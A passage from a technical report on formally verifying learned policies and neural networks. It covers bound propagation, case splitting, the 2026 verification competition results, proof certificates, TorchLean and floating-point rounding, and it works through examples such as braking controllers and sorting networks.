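5. A policy is safe or unsafe only in a particular environment, so a proof needs a model of that environment.

There is some truth in all of them, but most also apply to ordinary software to a lesser degree.

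### Choosing what to prove

In the binary addition task, a model that got stuck could switch to a recursive program that was easier to prove correct. Someone proving a property of a trained network usually has to work with the weights that training produced.

Claude's no-crash theorems cover libraries that nobody designed for proof, and people can train networks with verification in mind. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) mentions training methods that optimize the same kind of bounds that a verifier later uses.

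A policy's weights can even be set without training. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, in a loop much like vericoding. Each task includes a formal requirement and a mathematical model of the environment, with the probability of each outcome. After the language model writes the weights, a program called Storm computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If that probability is too low, the language model tries again. In all 18 runs, across three environments, the first set of weights already reached the best possible probability, so these runs hardly tested the feedback. A policy written from a description also lacks the knowledge extracted from data that people usually want from training. Still, a tool can sometimes choose weights just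 as it chooses code, so this premise describes a difference of degree.

### Structure and the number of cases

The proof about the array program needed a loop invariant. A feed-forward network, the simplest common kind, has no loop, so a proof about it doesn't need one. The network passes its inputs through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that this structure makes networks easy to translate into formulas for an SMT solver.

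A learned policy is hard to verify because of the number of cases. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (Huybrechs, 2025) shows that a ReLU is an if-statement that returns x if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 combinations of branches.

The array program has just as many possible paths. On an array of 301 elements, it tests whether a[i] > m 300 times, which gives 2^300 paths. The proof doesn't have to list them, because one short invariant is true after all of them. For most trained networks, nobody knows a statement that would make listing the paths unnecessary.

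There are exceptions. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained networks to carry out graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths. At each step, every node of the graph is in one of a fixed, finite set of states and receives exactly one message, so the researchers could go through the possible transitions and confirm that they matched the algorithm. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, but the guarantee covers graphs of any size, for the same reason that an invariant covers arrays of any length.

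To get this result, the researchers had to train the networks on the algorithm's intermediate steps. When they withheld the steps for one algorithm, breadth-first search, no network reached a perfect score. Trained weights can have a structure that proofs can use, so this difference is also one of degree. It is still a large difference, because here the researchers already knew the structure and built it in.

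### What a pedestrian looks like

Suppose someone wants to prove that a car with a camera brakes for pedestrians. The theorem would be

```
for every image x that shows a pedestrian ahead,
    policy(x) = brake
```

Proving this requires a definition of "shows a pedestrian" for a grid of pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that no exact definition exists, and that anyone who could reliably extract the number and location of pedestrians from an image would already have solved the original problem. Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a definition based on legs, torso, arms and head, and observes that those have no formal definition either.

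People often train a network because they can't write the rule themselves, so specifications tend to be missing where learned policies are most useful. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes not needing an explicit specification as an advantage of neural networks.

Many other requirements are easy to formalize. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give an example of an office robot. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, its instructions are roughly

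```
always eventually (in office 1)
and always eventually (in office 2)
and always (conference room busy → not in conference room)
and eventually (in break room)
```

"Always eventually" means that however long the robot has been running, it will visit the office again. A related logic adds measurements and time limits, so it can express "the gap stays above two metres for the next ten seconds". A policy that receives the gap and closing speed as numbers does not have the pedestrian problem.

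*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) suggests that systems with cameras can also avoid the need to define a pedestrian. It would leave the human detector unspecified and require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement is easy to write because it refers to distances rather than pixels. But proving that the car meets it still takes a model of which images the camera produces when there is an object ahead, and that model is missing.

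Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a simulator as the model. Let s be a description of a scene, including the position of every pedestrian, g the simulator that turns it into an image, and f the network. The theorem then has the form

```
for every scene s:  Φ(s, f(g(s)))
```

where Φ is the requirement, such as "if s has a pedestrian ahead, the output is to brake". This is precise because s lists the pedestrians. The researchers tried it on a toy driving problem.

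Newer work uses more realistic images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a small image generator whose settings stand for physical conditions such as lighting. On an emergency-braking benchmark with colour images, the method resolved over 80% of the state space. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images that a 3D model of a scene can produce when the camera's position and angle are uncertain.

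The resulting guarantees apply to the real car only to the extent that the simulator's images are accurate. They don't cover, for example, a pedestrian in a costume that the simulator can't render.

Ordinary software also has specification gaps. For example, somebody has to decide what an attacker on Signal can see. But people can write down a candidate answer and argue about it, whereas there is no adequate definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This is a difference in kind for policies that work from camera images, but it does not affect policies that receive measured distances and speeds.

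### Properties that are false somewhere

No tool can prove a false statement, and training usually aims for good results on average, not on every input. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared their networks with a standard one on breadth-first search. On graphs with 1,600 nodes, the standard network was right about 98.5% of the nodes but got 0.0% of the graphs completely right. If its errors were independent, the chance of a perfect graph would be

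```
0.985^1600 ≈ 3 × 10^-11
```

so "the answer is correct" would be false on practically every graph of that size.

Ordinary programs often start out wrong too. Claude's failed proofs revealed hundreds of bugs, and some bugs take only one extra line to fix. But one weight in a network can affect the answers to a huge number of inputs, so a change that corrects one answer may make others wrong.

The alternative is to retrain the network. When a verifier rejects a network, it can often supply a counterexample, which Seshia and colleagues point out can be added to the training data. The new weights then need a new proof, and this process is not guaranteed to end. Vericoding loops are not guaranteed to end either, and edits to ordinary code can also break proofs elsewhere, as happened in some Vero repositories. Both kinds of repair are unpredictable, though repairing a network is more so.

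### The world around the policy

Seshia and colleagues describe verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. In the proofs about compiled libraries, the environment was represented by models of the processor and Linux. Traffic is harder to model because it has no equivalent of the manual that a processor's makers try to follow, and Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables.

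A common solution is to let the modeled environment do more than the real one can. But if a traffic model allows a pedestrian to appear anywhere at any moment, no way of driving is safe in the model, and the verifier reports dangers that would never occur.

This problem is serious, but it affects any software that acts on the physical world, whether it was learned or written by hand. A proof about the handwritten rule "brake if d < 3v" needs the same model of cars and roads.

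### A sorting routine and a network trained to sort

Sorting separates these problems well, because it involves no camera and no traffic and has a complete specification. Veličković and Blundell (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, use it as their example. The input is a finite list of integers, and the output must be the same integers in ascending order. In Dafny, the postconditions are

```
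ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

The top line requires ascending order. The other requires each number to occur as often as it did before, which rules out a program that fills the array with zeros. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and moves it to its place among the sorted ones. Its main invariant is that the numbers handled so far are in order and the array still holds the original numbers. The proof covers arrays of every length. Veličković and Blundell wrote that neural networks could not provide guarantees like this even for sorting.

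*Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021) describes small experiments with networks trained to sort three to five numbers between 0 and 1. A network passed if its mean squared error was below 0.00001, which allows a typical error of about 0.003. It might return 0.203 in place of 0.2, which is close enough for many uses. But the multiset condition requires the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, so a provable specification for such a network would have to relax that condition to allow some error.

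Networks that choose their outputs from a fixed set of integers avoid this problem. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to sort 16 different integers. The networks reached 100% accuracy, but each had learned one of two methods, depending on its random starting weights. Networks with the worse method failed on shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56. Random tests almost never include such a list, and for lists of 32 numbers the expected frequency was about 10^-39.

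Training on longer lists, where neighbouring values are closer together, made the networks better at handling consecutive numbers but worse at handling large gaps. Retraining on counterexamples could cause the same trade-off. In one experiment, a small change in the scale of the starting weights was enough to make all 100 networks learn the better method, but the evidence that this method works comes from tests rather than a proof.

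A network trained on the steps of a known algorithm may not follow them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained a standard network on the steps of insertion sort. For 32 of 64 test lists, they could read the sorted list from the network's internal state after four steps, while insertion sort took 14 or 15. The network had apparently found a shortcut, so a proof based on insertion sort would not apply to it.

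They then designed a network with much of the algorithm built in, including the results of all comparisons between neighbours. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. When it was trained without an extra signal for when to stop moving a number, it sorted no test lists, even at length 16.

A network whose weights nobody trained can sort exactly. Huybrechs builds one from two formulas:

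```
max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y
min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x)
```

For 7 and 4, the two formulas give 3 + 4 = 7 as the larger number and 4 − 0 = 4 as the smaller. Many such comparisons, arranged in the fixed pattern of an algorithm called bitonic sort, make a network that sorts perfectly, apart from rounding. The largest network sorts 16,384 numbers and has 112 billion weights, all but 15.4 million of them zero. Its correctness follows from the two formulas and the existing proof of bitonic sort.

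By contrast, the smallest trained network that passed the 2021 test for five numbers had 1,446 weights and no such proof. The main obstacle here is that training produces weights without an explanation of why they work, rather than the program's size or the fact that it is a network. A vericoding model writes the program and the proof together.

### What "extend to learned policies" can mean

A proof about a learned policy can mean five things. The policy from the first section, which brakes when 1.7v − 0.6d + 0.2 is positive, illustrates the differences.

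The narrowest kind of proof is about the network's outputs, such as "the car brakes whenever the gap is at most 10 metres and the closing speed is between 5 and 10 metres per second". Over that range, the formula is smallest at v = 5 and d = 10, where it equals 8.5 − 6 + 0.2 = 2.7, so the statement is true. Such a proof covers individual decisions but not their consequences. It must also be about the network that runs in the car. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TORCHLEAN* that verifiers often examine an exported copy, which can differ from the deployed network in details such as rounding.

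A proof about the closed loop covers what happens over time. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed and the brakes reduce the closing speed by 8 metres per second every second. The car then needs v²/16 metres to stop closing the gap:

| Closing speed | Policy starts braking at | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 85 m | 56 m |
| 50 m/s | 142 m | 156 m |

At 50 metres per second the car crashes, even though the policy brakes whenever d is below 2.8v. On a wet road, where the brakes are half as strong, it also crashes at 30 metres per second, because it needs about 113 metres to stop. A closed-loop proof could show that the car never hits anything, but only for the roads and brakes in the model.

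A developer can also leave the network unproved and put proved code around it. A shield, which overrides dangerous actions, can be an ordinary written program, so vericoding applies to it directly. The shield can keep the car safe whatever the weights are, as long as the model of the car is right and the shield receives correct values for d and v. It does not make the policy good at driving. For example, a shield could keep a parked car safe by never letting it move.

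A proved program can also replace the network, as Tegmark proposes. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* mentions two methods from 2018. PIRL searches for a program in a restricted language, using the trained policy as a guide. VIPER extracts a decision tree (a series of simple tests) and verifies the tree. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes planning programs and proofs about them. The replacement can have all the guarantees that vericoding offers, but they don't apply to the original network, and the new program may perform worse. Nobody knows what program to write for recognizing pedestrians.

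For a large model, such as a language model, people might settle for a proof about average behaviour, for example that it makes mistakes on at most 1% of inputs from a given source. Such a proof does not identify which inputs the model gets wrong, and it does not cover inputs from other sources. The sorting networks' trouble with consecutive numbers would hardly affect their average error rate on random lists, but someone sorting consecutive invoice numbers could run into it every day. A policy's actions also affect what it observes next, so one mistake can lead it to situations that were rare in the original source.

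## Proving properties of a fixed neural network

The narrowest kind of proof about a learned policy covers a single pass through the network. The weights are fixed, and the claim has the form

```
for every input x in a region X,  the output f(x) satisfies a condition C
```

This is a contract like the ones in Dafny, with the region as the precondition and the condition as the postcondition. Proving it is hard because the network's function can bend in a huge number of places.

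The braking policy with three weights had no bends, so checking one corner of the input range was enough. That doesn't work for a network with ReLUs. Here is a small one with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

If x2 is 0.5, y equals 0.5 at both ends of x1's range but 0 in the middle. A person may notice that y is the distance between x1 and x2, so y can't exceed 1, but a verifier starts with only the weights. Suppose the verifier has to prove the weaker claim that y is at most 1.5.

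### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the top of an input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where the weight is negative. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. For the small network this gives

```
x1 − x2 is in [−1, 1],  so h1 is in [0, 1]
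x2 − x1 is in [−1, 1],  so h2 is in [0, 1]
y = h1 + h2 is in [0, 2]
```

The output never leaves this range, so the bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that y is at most 1.5. The calculation adds the two maximums as if they could occur together, but h1 reaches 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and h2 is then 0.

Interval bounds are cheap, and when they prove a property, it holds. When they fail, the property may still be true.

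### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each unit by a linear function of the inputs instead of a constant. A ReLU is undecided if its input z can be either negative or positive, so that z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. Its graph then lies between two lines:

```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u·(z − l)/(u − l)      for any α from 0 to 1
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the small network l is −1 and u is 1, so

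```
h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2
y  ≤ 1
```

The inputs cancel in the sum, and the bound is the true maximum. George and colleagues explain that linear bounds keep the correlations between units, which intervals lose.

Linear bounds are not always this good. Let z be x1 − x2 again, and take a network with the output

```
t = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 0.5)
```

As z grows from 0 to 1, t rises to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so its maximum is 0.5. Using the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line with α = 0.25 for the other gives

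```
t ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 0.5·(z − 0.5) = 0.75
```

No other α gives a smaller bound, so this method can't prove that t is at most 0.6. A poor choice of α gives a larger bound, such as 1 when α = 0. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for good values of α, much as training searches for good weights.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can also split the input region so that an undecided ReLU is definitely on or definitely off in each part. For the network that computes y, one split is enough:

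```
if x1 ≥ x2:  h1 = x1 − x2,  h2 = 0,        so y = x1 − x2 ≤ 1
if x1 ≤ x2:  h1 = 0,        h2 = x2 − x1,  so y = x2 − x1 ≤ 1
```

Every input belongs to at least one of the cases, so y is at most 1 everywhere. Even interval bounds prove each case.

Splitting also makes the claim about t provable. If z ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0, so t is 0. If z ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z, and using the lower line with α = 0.5 for the second gives t ≤ 0.5. This bound is enough to prove the claim, even though the second ReLU could still be on or off. Combining splitting and bounding in this way is called branch and bound. A verifier repeats it until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

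Splitting n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases, and sometimes a verifier needs all of them. For example, if n copies of the network for y each have their own inputs, their outputs add up to at most n. Suppose a verifier that uses interval bounds tries to prove that the total is at most n + 0.5. Each copy adds 1 to the bound if the verifier has fixed the sign of its x1 − x2, and 2 if it hasn't. Even one unsplit copy raises the bound to n + 1, which is too high, so every case has to fix all n signs. There are 2^n ways to do that, which means 1,024 cases for 10 copies and more than a billion for 30.

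Linear bounds prove the same claim without splitting, which is why so much research in this field goes into better bounds. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, combines optimized linear bounds with splitting and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

Other tools work more like the SMT solvers behind Dafny. Reluplex (2017) and its successor Marabou (2019) treat the weighted sums as linear constraints and at first allow a ReLU's input and output to have values that violate the ReLU function. The solver repairs these violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into cases only if the repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records why a combination of on and off choices fails, so it can avoid others that would fail for the same reason.

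### Why no method is fast on every network

In the paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that answering these queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every such query in time polynomial in the network's size.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem 3-SAT, the puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate this clause:

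```
1 − ReLU(c − a − b)
```

The result is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 for every other choice. Inputs to a network can also be fractions, so a second output has to detect them. The formula x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, because it is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a verifier can determine whether some input satisfies all the clauses and keeps the second output at zero, it has solved the puzzle.

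*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, half of which are solvable. It is meant to catch bugs in verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right, so even problems that are very hard in the worst case can be manageable at this size.

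NP-completeness is also a milder obstacle than the one ordinary program verification faces. No algorithm can decide every property of every program with loops, even with unlimited time. For a fixed ReLU network, splitting eventually finishes, because there are finitely many cases and each is a problem in linear arithmetic.

### The aircraft networks

The classic test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the two aircraft's positions and movements, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

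One of the original ten properties requires that the network not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The precondition is a set of ranges for the five inputs, and the postcondition is that some other score is lower.

Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, which allowed 116 seconds per query, three tools solved all 186, many in about two seconds. The property holds in 139 of the queries and fails in 47.

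### What the 2026 competition measured

The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 queries in total. The organizers have not yet created a fixed set of benchmarks for measuring progress from year to year.

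α,β-CROWN won in 2026, answering 3,164 of the regular queries, or 93.8%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
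| Images in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but left more than a third of the queries about the small transformers unsettled. This is partly because the transformer benchmark leaves out any property that a basic version of CROWN can prove, while some of the VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change.

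Most of the image properties are about robustness, requiring the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most a small amount. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by only 0.00025 degrees. Several tools settled 99 of its 100 queries, but these proofs fall far short of guaranteeing that a robot recognizes objects as it moves around a room.

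A benchmark about a taxiing aircraft covers more of what a policy has to handle. The aircraft's controller works from camera images, so the benchmark joins it to a network that generates those images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, but the results apply only to generated images.

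The sentence benchmark turns a sentence and several rephrasings into points in a 30-dimensional space, draws the smallest box around them, and requires the network to classify everything in the box the same way. About 61% of these properties are false. Some of the counterexamples may be points that no actual sentence produces, because the box contains much more than the points used to draw it. Even with a perfect verifier, how much a result means depends on how well the region represents real inputs.

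### Training a network so that it can be proved

Ordinary training penalizes wrong answers on examples. Certified training also penalizes a bad worst case, as computed by bound propagation:

```
loss = (1 − k) · (loss on examples) + k · (loss on the worst-case bounds)
```

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For the small network with output y, interval bounds gave a worst case of 2 when the true worst case was 1. This training pushes the weights towards values that keep this gap small, so the verifier has less splitting to do.

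The price is accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers that Kaulen trained this way, including these four:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
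| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A permitted change of 2/255 means each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 2. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and ordinary networks classify well over 90% of its images correctly. Allowing for changes of 8/255 lowers accuracy to 57%, and only about a third of the images get a guarantee. That would be a large loss of accuracy for a policy that has to recognize what is in front of a car.

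Some guarantees are missing because the verifier, α,β-CROWN, reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If every query that timed out for the wide network were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network looks worse in the table but might be the more robust of the two. The competition included 60 queries about these six classifiers, many of them chosen because they were hard, and the winner settled 38.

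### Who checks the verifier?

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. But when a proof succeeds, most verifiers output only one word, so the user has to trust the whole verifier.

The competition gives reasons for caution. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, yet eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers and the winner had one. The tool with by far the most, 955, had a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

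False proofs are harder to catch. A tool that reports that a property holds gets full marks, even if it is wrong, unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. This benchmark includes only images for which an earlier search found no counterexample, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The scores don't establish whether its result on the vision transformers reflects a real advance or a bug.

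The verifier should produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The same remedy lets vericoding use an untrusted model. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Their method relies on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that they can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together to give an obvious contradiction.

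For the small network, take the case x1 ≥ x2 and suppose that y could exceed 1.5. Then

```
x1 − x2 > 1.5      (the supposed violation)
    −x1 ≥ −1       (x1 is at most 1)
     x2 ≥ 0        (x2 is at least 0)
---------------------------------------
      0 > 0.5      (the sum)
```

The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers, 1, 1 and 1. A full certificate lists the splits and the multipliers for every case. The checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the cases cover the whole region, regardless of how the verifier chose its splits. But a proof with a million cases has a million entries, so certificates can be very large.

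Certificates are not yet standard practice. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them from every tool as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### TorchLean

George and colleagues bring this approach into Lean with TorchLean. TorchLean also addresses their concern that an exported copy of a network may treat padding or the order of dimensions differently from the network in use.

In TorchLean, a user writes the network in Lean, using a style similar to the Python library PyTorch. The system converts the network into a graph of basic operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, each with one mathematical definition. The same graph can run on ordinary numbers, intervals or linear bounds.

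This makes it possible to prove the bounds correct in general, not just for one network. For each operation, Lean has to check that if the inputs lie within their ranges, the output lies within the computed range. The result for a whole network follows by induction over the operations in its graph.

TorchLean's own search for bounds is fairly basic, so it can also use certificates from outside solvers such as α,β-CROWN. A certificate contains a range and linear bounds for each step, the chosen values of α, and possibly a list of ReLUs fixed on or off. A checker written in Lean recomputes the steps. The intended guarantee is

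```
check(network, property, certificate) = true
    implies  the network has the property
```

Only some of the system has a proof behind it:

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval and linear bounds | Proved for a selected set of operations |
| Conversion of a network into a graph | Proved for a limited class of simple programs |
| Gradients computed by backpropagation | Proved over real numbers for supported operations |
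| Certificates from outside solvers | Checked by a program written in Lean |
| Model of 32-bit arithmetic | Proved to match a mathematical model of rounding, if nothing overflows |
| GPU code and the processor's own arithmetic | Assumed |

The measured examples are small. One is a classifier for handwritten digits with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 in every input. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. With no hidden layer there are no undecided ReLUs, so this example avoids the main difficulty.

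A harder test used 30 queries in the competition's style about networks for MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. TorchLean's interval bounds proved none, and its linear bounds proved six. An outside solver running α-CROWN found bounds good enough to prove 13, but these proofs count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker has replayed them.

The checks in this test also used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic Lean's kernel cannot check. An accepted certificate therefore means that a Lean program ran and returned "true". This is a weaker guarantee than a theorem the kernel has checked, because it also depends on Lean's compiler and the processor's arithmetic.

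Using TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic removes some of that dependence but is extremely slow. One step in training a small controller, a search for inputs that violate a stability condition, took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, so a proof can be valid for the real-number version of a network and false for the floating-point version that runs. Here is a made-up network with one input between 0.5 and 1:

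```
y = ReLU((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216)
```

Over the real numbers, y equals x, so y is always at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the values near 16,777,216 are so far apart that adding x to it rounds back to 16,777,216, and y is always 0. A car that brakes whenever y is at least 0.5 would therefore never brake, even though the proof over the real numbers shows that it always does.

The result also depends on the order of operations. If the program subtracts the two large numbers first and then adds x, the answer is right. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network on the same machine can give different results.

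Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a verifier whose theory is correct for real numbers can still be wrong about deployed networks. George and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper in which Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to defeat robustness claims that a verifier had supposedly proved. An attacker could look for such errors, so it isn't safe to dismiss them as rare accidents.

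Rounding probably affected the 2026 competition as well. In a benchmark about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each, so at least one property counted as both proved and disproved, yet no tool lost points. This is probably because the rules accept a counterexample if the output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, but don't treat such a counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof.

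One way to deal with rounding is to include it in the bounds, as the competition tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another is to verify the network's code directly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, study general software verifiers because these already model floating-point arithmetic and other low-level details. Either way, the proof has to assume a particular order of operations, and the deployed system has to follow it.

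### Verifiers written by AI

The tool that came second in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, was written by AI. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It answered 3,108 of the 3,373 regular queries, 56 fewer than the winner, and none of its answers were marked incorrect.

This is impressive, but the tool is vibe-coded, and Ladner and colleagues mention no proof that it is correct. Its clean record comes from testing, and the competition's tests are weak at catching false proofs. It is unclear whether AI models have written any proofs about trained networks, or any verified checkers for such proofs.

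A certificate checker would be a good target for vericoding. It is a short sequential program that receives all its input at the start, and its specification is clear: if it accepts a certificate, the network has the property. It could use exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own calculations. It would need only one proof, because the same checker would work for every network made of the operations it supports. Claude has already done a harder job of the same kind by writing a Lean kernel and a proof about it.

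The search for certificates is less suited to a language model. Linear bounds and case splitting involve a lot of routine arithmetic, which GPUs do well. A language model could help if it found a shortcut, such as the fact that h1 + h2 is the distance between x1 and x2, but trained weights seldom have such a simple description. A verified checker would make the answers more trustworthy but wouldn't speed up the search, so queries that time out today would still time out.

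## Proving that a learned controller keeps a system safe

A proof about one pass through a network covers one decision, but a controller makes many, and each decision changes what the controller observes next. So the braking policy with three weights can follow its rule at every moment and still crash at 50 metres per second.

A proof of safety over time has to be about the closed loop, meaning the policy and the system it steers taken together:

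```
x' = f(x, π(x))
```

Here x is the state (such as a position and a speed), π is the policy, and x' is the state one step later. The function f, called the dynamics, describes how the system responds to an action.

### An example with one number

Suppose the state is a single number that must stay between −1 and 1, and it moves like this:

```
x' = 0.5x + π(x)
```

Without control, the state halves at every step. The network's output pushes it up or down. Suppose a network verifier proves that |π(x)| ≤ 0.5 whenever |x| ≤ 1. Then, for any such x,

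```
|x'| ≤ 0.5·|x| + |π(x)| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
```

The next state is also in range, so the same argument applies to the step after it, and so on forever. The range from −1 to 1 is an invariant set, which is a set S with the property

```
x in S  implies  f(x, π(x)) in S
```

This is the same idea as a loop invariant in Dafny. If the system starts in S and S contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe. A bound of 0.6 on the network's output would not be enough, because a push of 0.6 at x = 1 leads to x = 1.1.

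Real systems also face disturbances such as gusts of wind. If we add a disturbance w of up to 0.1 in either direction to the sum, the state stays in range when 0.5 + |π(x)| + 0.1 ≤ 1, so the verifier now has to prove the tighter bound |π(x)| ≤ 0.4.

The work divides into two parts. A network verifier supplies the bound, and an ordinary proof does the rest. In Lean, the ordinary part could have this statement:

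```
theorem stays_in_range (p : ℝ → ℝ)
    (bound : ∀ x, |x| ≤ 1 → |p x| ≤ 0.4) :
    ∀ x w, |x| ≤ 1 → |w| ≤ 0.1 → |0.5 * x + p x + w| ≤ 1
```

Here `p` is the policy and `bound` is the verifier's result, which the theorem takes as an assumption. The network's weights do not appear in the proof, so if somebody retrains the network, only the bound needs checking again.

The bound is stricter than it has to be. The policy π(x) = −x breaks it, yet without a disturbance it gives x' = −0.5x, which moves the state towards zero. What safety requires in that case is

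```
−1 − 0.5x ≤ π(x) ≤ 1 − 0.5x
```

This condition depends on the state, because a large push is dangerous only in the wrong direction. Network verifiers can check it too, since it is linear in the input and the output.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

An invariant set is harder to find when the system has more than one dimension. Suppose a cart's position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1, and the controller sets only the acceleration. At position 1 and speed 1, the cart leaves the range whatever the controller does. An invariant set must exclude that state and every state that leads to it.

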